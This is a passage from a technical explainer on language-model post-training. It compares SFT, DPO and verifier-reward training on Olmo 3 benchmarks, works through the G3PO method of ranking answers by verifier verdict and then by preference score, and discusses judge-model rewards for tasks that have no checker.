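| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |

DPO improved both models' AIME and programming scores but lowered the 7B model's MATH score by 2.0 points, much more than the typical variation of 0.25 points between runs. It also lowered both models' scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Training with verifier rewards more than reversed those losses. The data for that training included more than 30,000 prompts with constraints that a program can check.

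Ettinger and colleagues also ran the verifier stage on the 7B model with and without DPO before it. Comparing these runs shows what each stage adds, which can't be determined from a finished pipeline's scores alone.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then verifier rewards | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
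| SFT, then DPO, then verifier rewards | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did at least as well as verifier rewards alone on mathematics and clearly better on code. The result of Li's GSM8K experiment, where a GRPO variant finished well ahead of DPO, therefore does not hold in general. The comparison favours DPO in that the preference pairs gave the model access to a stronger model's reasoning, while the verifier stage used only the model's own answers. The verifier stage also ran for only 1,000 steps. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps, the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1% and had not levelled off.

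Another result from the same models complicates the case for anchoring. Continued SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7B development model's average from 70.3% to 64.5%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9%. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned from better examples, so it had nothing to gain by imitating these but could still learn from how they differed from much worse ones. Adding an SFT term to DPO would have pulled the model towards the same responses and might well have done harm, so whether an anchor helps depends on how good the chosen responses are.

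Verifier training also takes a lot of computing power. Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens in this stage, and generating them took about 5 times as much computing power as the training updates for the 32B model and 14 times as much for the 7B model. DPO needs each response only once, so it takes little computing power as a first stage.

### Using both signals at once

A verifier cannot tell a clear proof from a muddled one that ends in the same number. A preference model can, but it may also favour a well-written wrong answer. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, combined the two in November 2026. Their method ranks the answers in a group by the verifier's verdict and uses a preference score only to order answers with the same verdict. The scorer is a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution as well as its result. The advantage then depends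 only on an answer's rank $\rho$:

$$A=2-(\rho-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In the G3PO example, three of the six answers are correct, but the answer with the highest preference score is wrong. Ranking by preference alone would give that answer the maximum advantage of 2. G3PO ranks it fourth, with an advantage of −0.4.

When fewer than half of the answers are correct, the formula reinforces some wrong ones. With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages from first to last are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The two highest-rated wrong answers get positive advantages, so the update makes them more likely, whereas GRPO would give all six wrong answers −0.58. When all eight answers are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but G3PO reinforces the four that the preference model rates highest. This may help if those four contain better reasoning, but it does harm if they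 are only more persuasive.

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two medical tasks whose answers a program can check. G3PO averaged 59.5% on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, compared with 57.7% for GRPO and 54.7% for ranking by preference alone. It averaged 65.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 62.7% for GRPO. They also report gains in mathematics with a 7B mathematics model.

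GRPO had no preference score in those runs, so G3PO's extra information could explain why GRPO did worse. Pronesti and colleagues therefore also trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. G3PO still did better, which they attribute to putting correctness first. That explanation is incomplete, because one of their sums gave the verifier 80% of the weight. If the preference score lies between 0 and 1, any sum that gives the verifier more than half the weight ranks the answers in the same order as G3PO. Any advantage over the 80% sum must then come from G3PO's evenly spaced ranks, which prevent large gaps in the preference score from dominating an update.

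### Where no checker exists

Many requests have no single right answer, but parts of them may be checkable. A program can confirm that a summary has three paragraphs and mentions a required word, even though it cannot judge the summary as a whole. In Olmo 3's training, a response earned a reward of 1 only if it met every such constraint in the prompt. Some tasks also have steps that a program can verify. On the risk-of-bias task, a model trained with rewards for correct steps averaged 60.8%, slightly more than G3PO.

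If a good reference answer exists, a judge model can compare the response with it. Olmo 3's training used Qwen3-32B as the judge, with scores between 0 and 1. This suits questions whose correct answer can be worded in different ways. Pronesti and colleagues report that their method also works on open-ended medical questions graded against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Both approaches give the judge something specific to check, so style affects the score less.

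For requests with no reference answer, Olmo 3 had the judge score the response alone. The reward is then again an estimate of general quality, subject to the biases that affect preference labels. Training with verifier and judge rewards also reversed some of DPO's gains. The 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6% after DPO to 74.2% after the first run with these rewards and 69.1% after the extended run, the same as after SFT.
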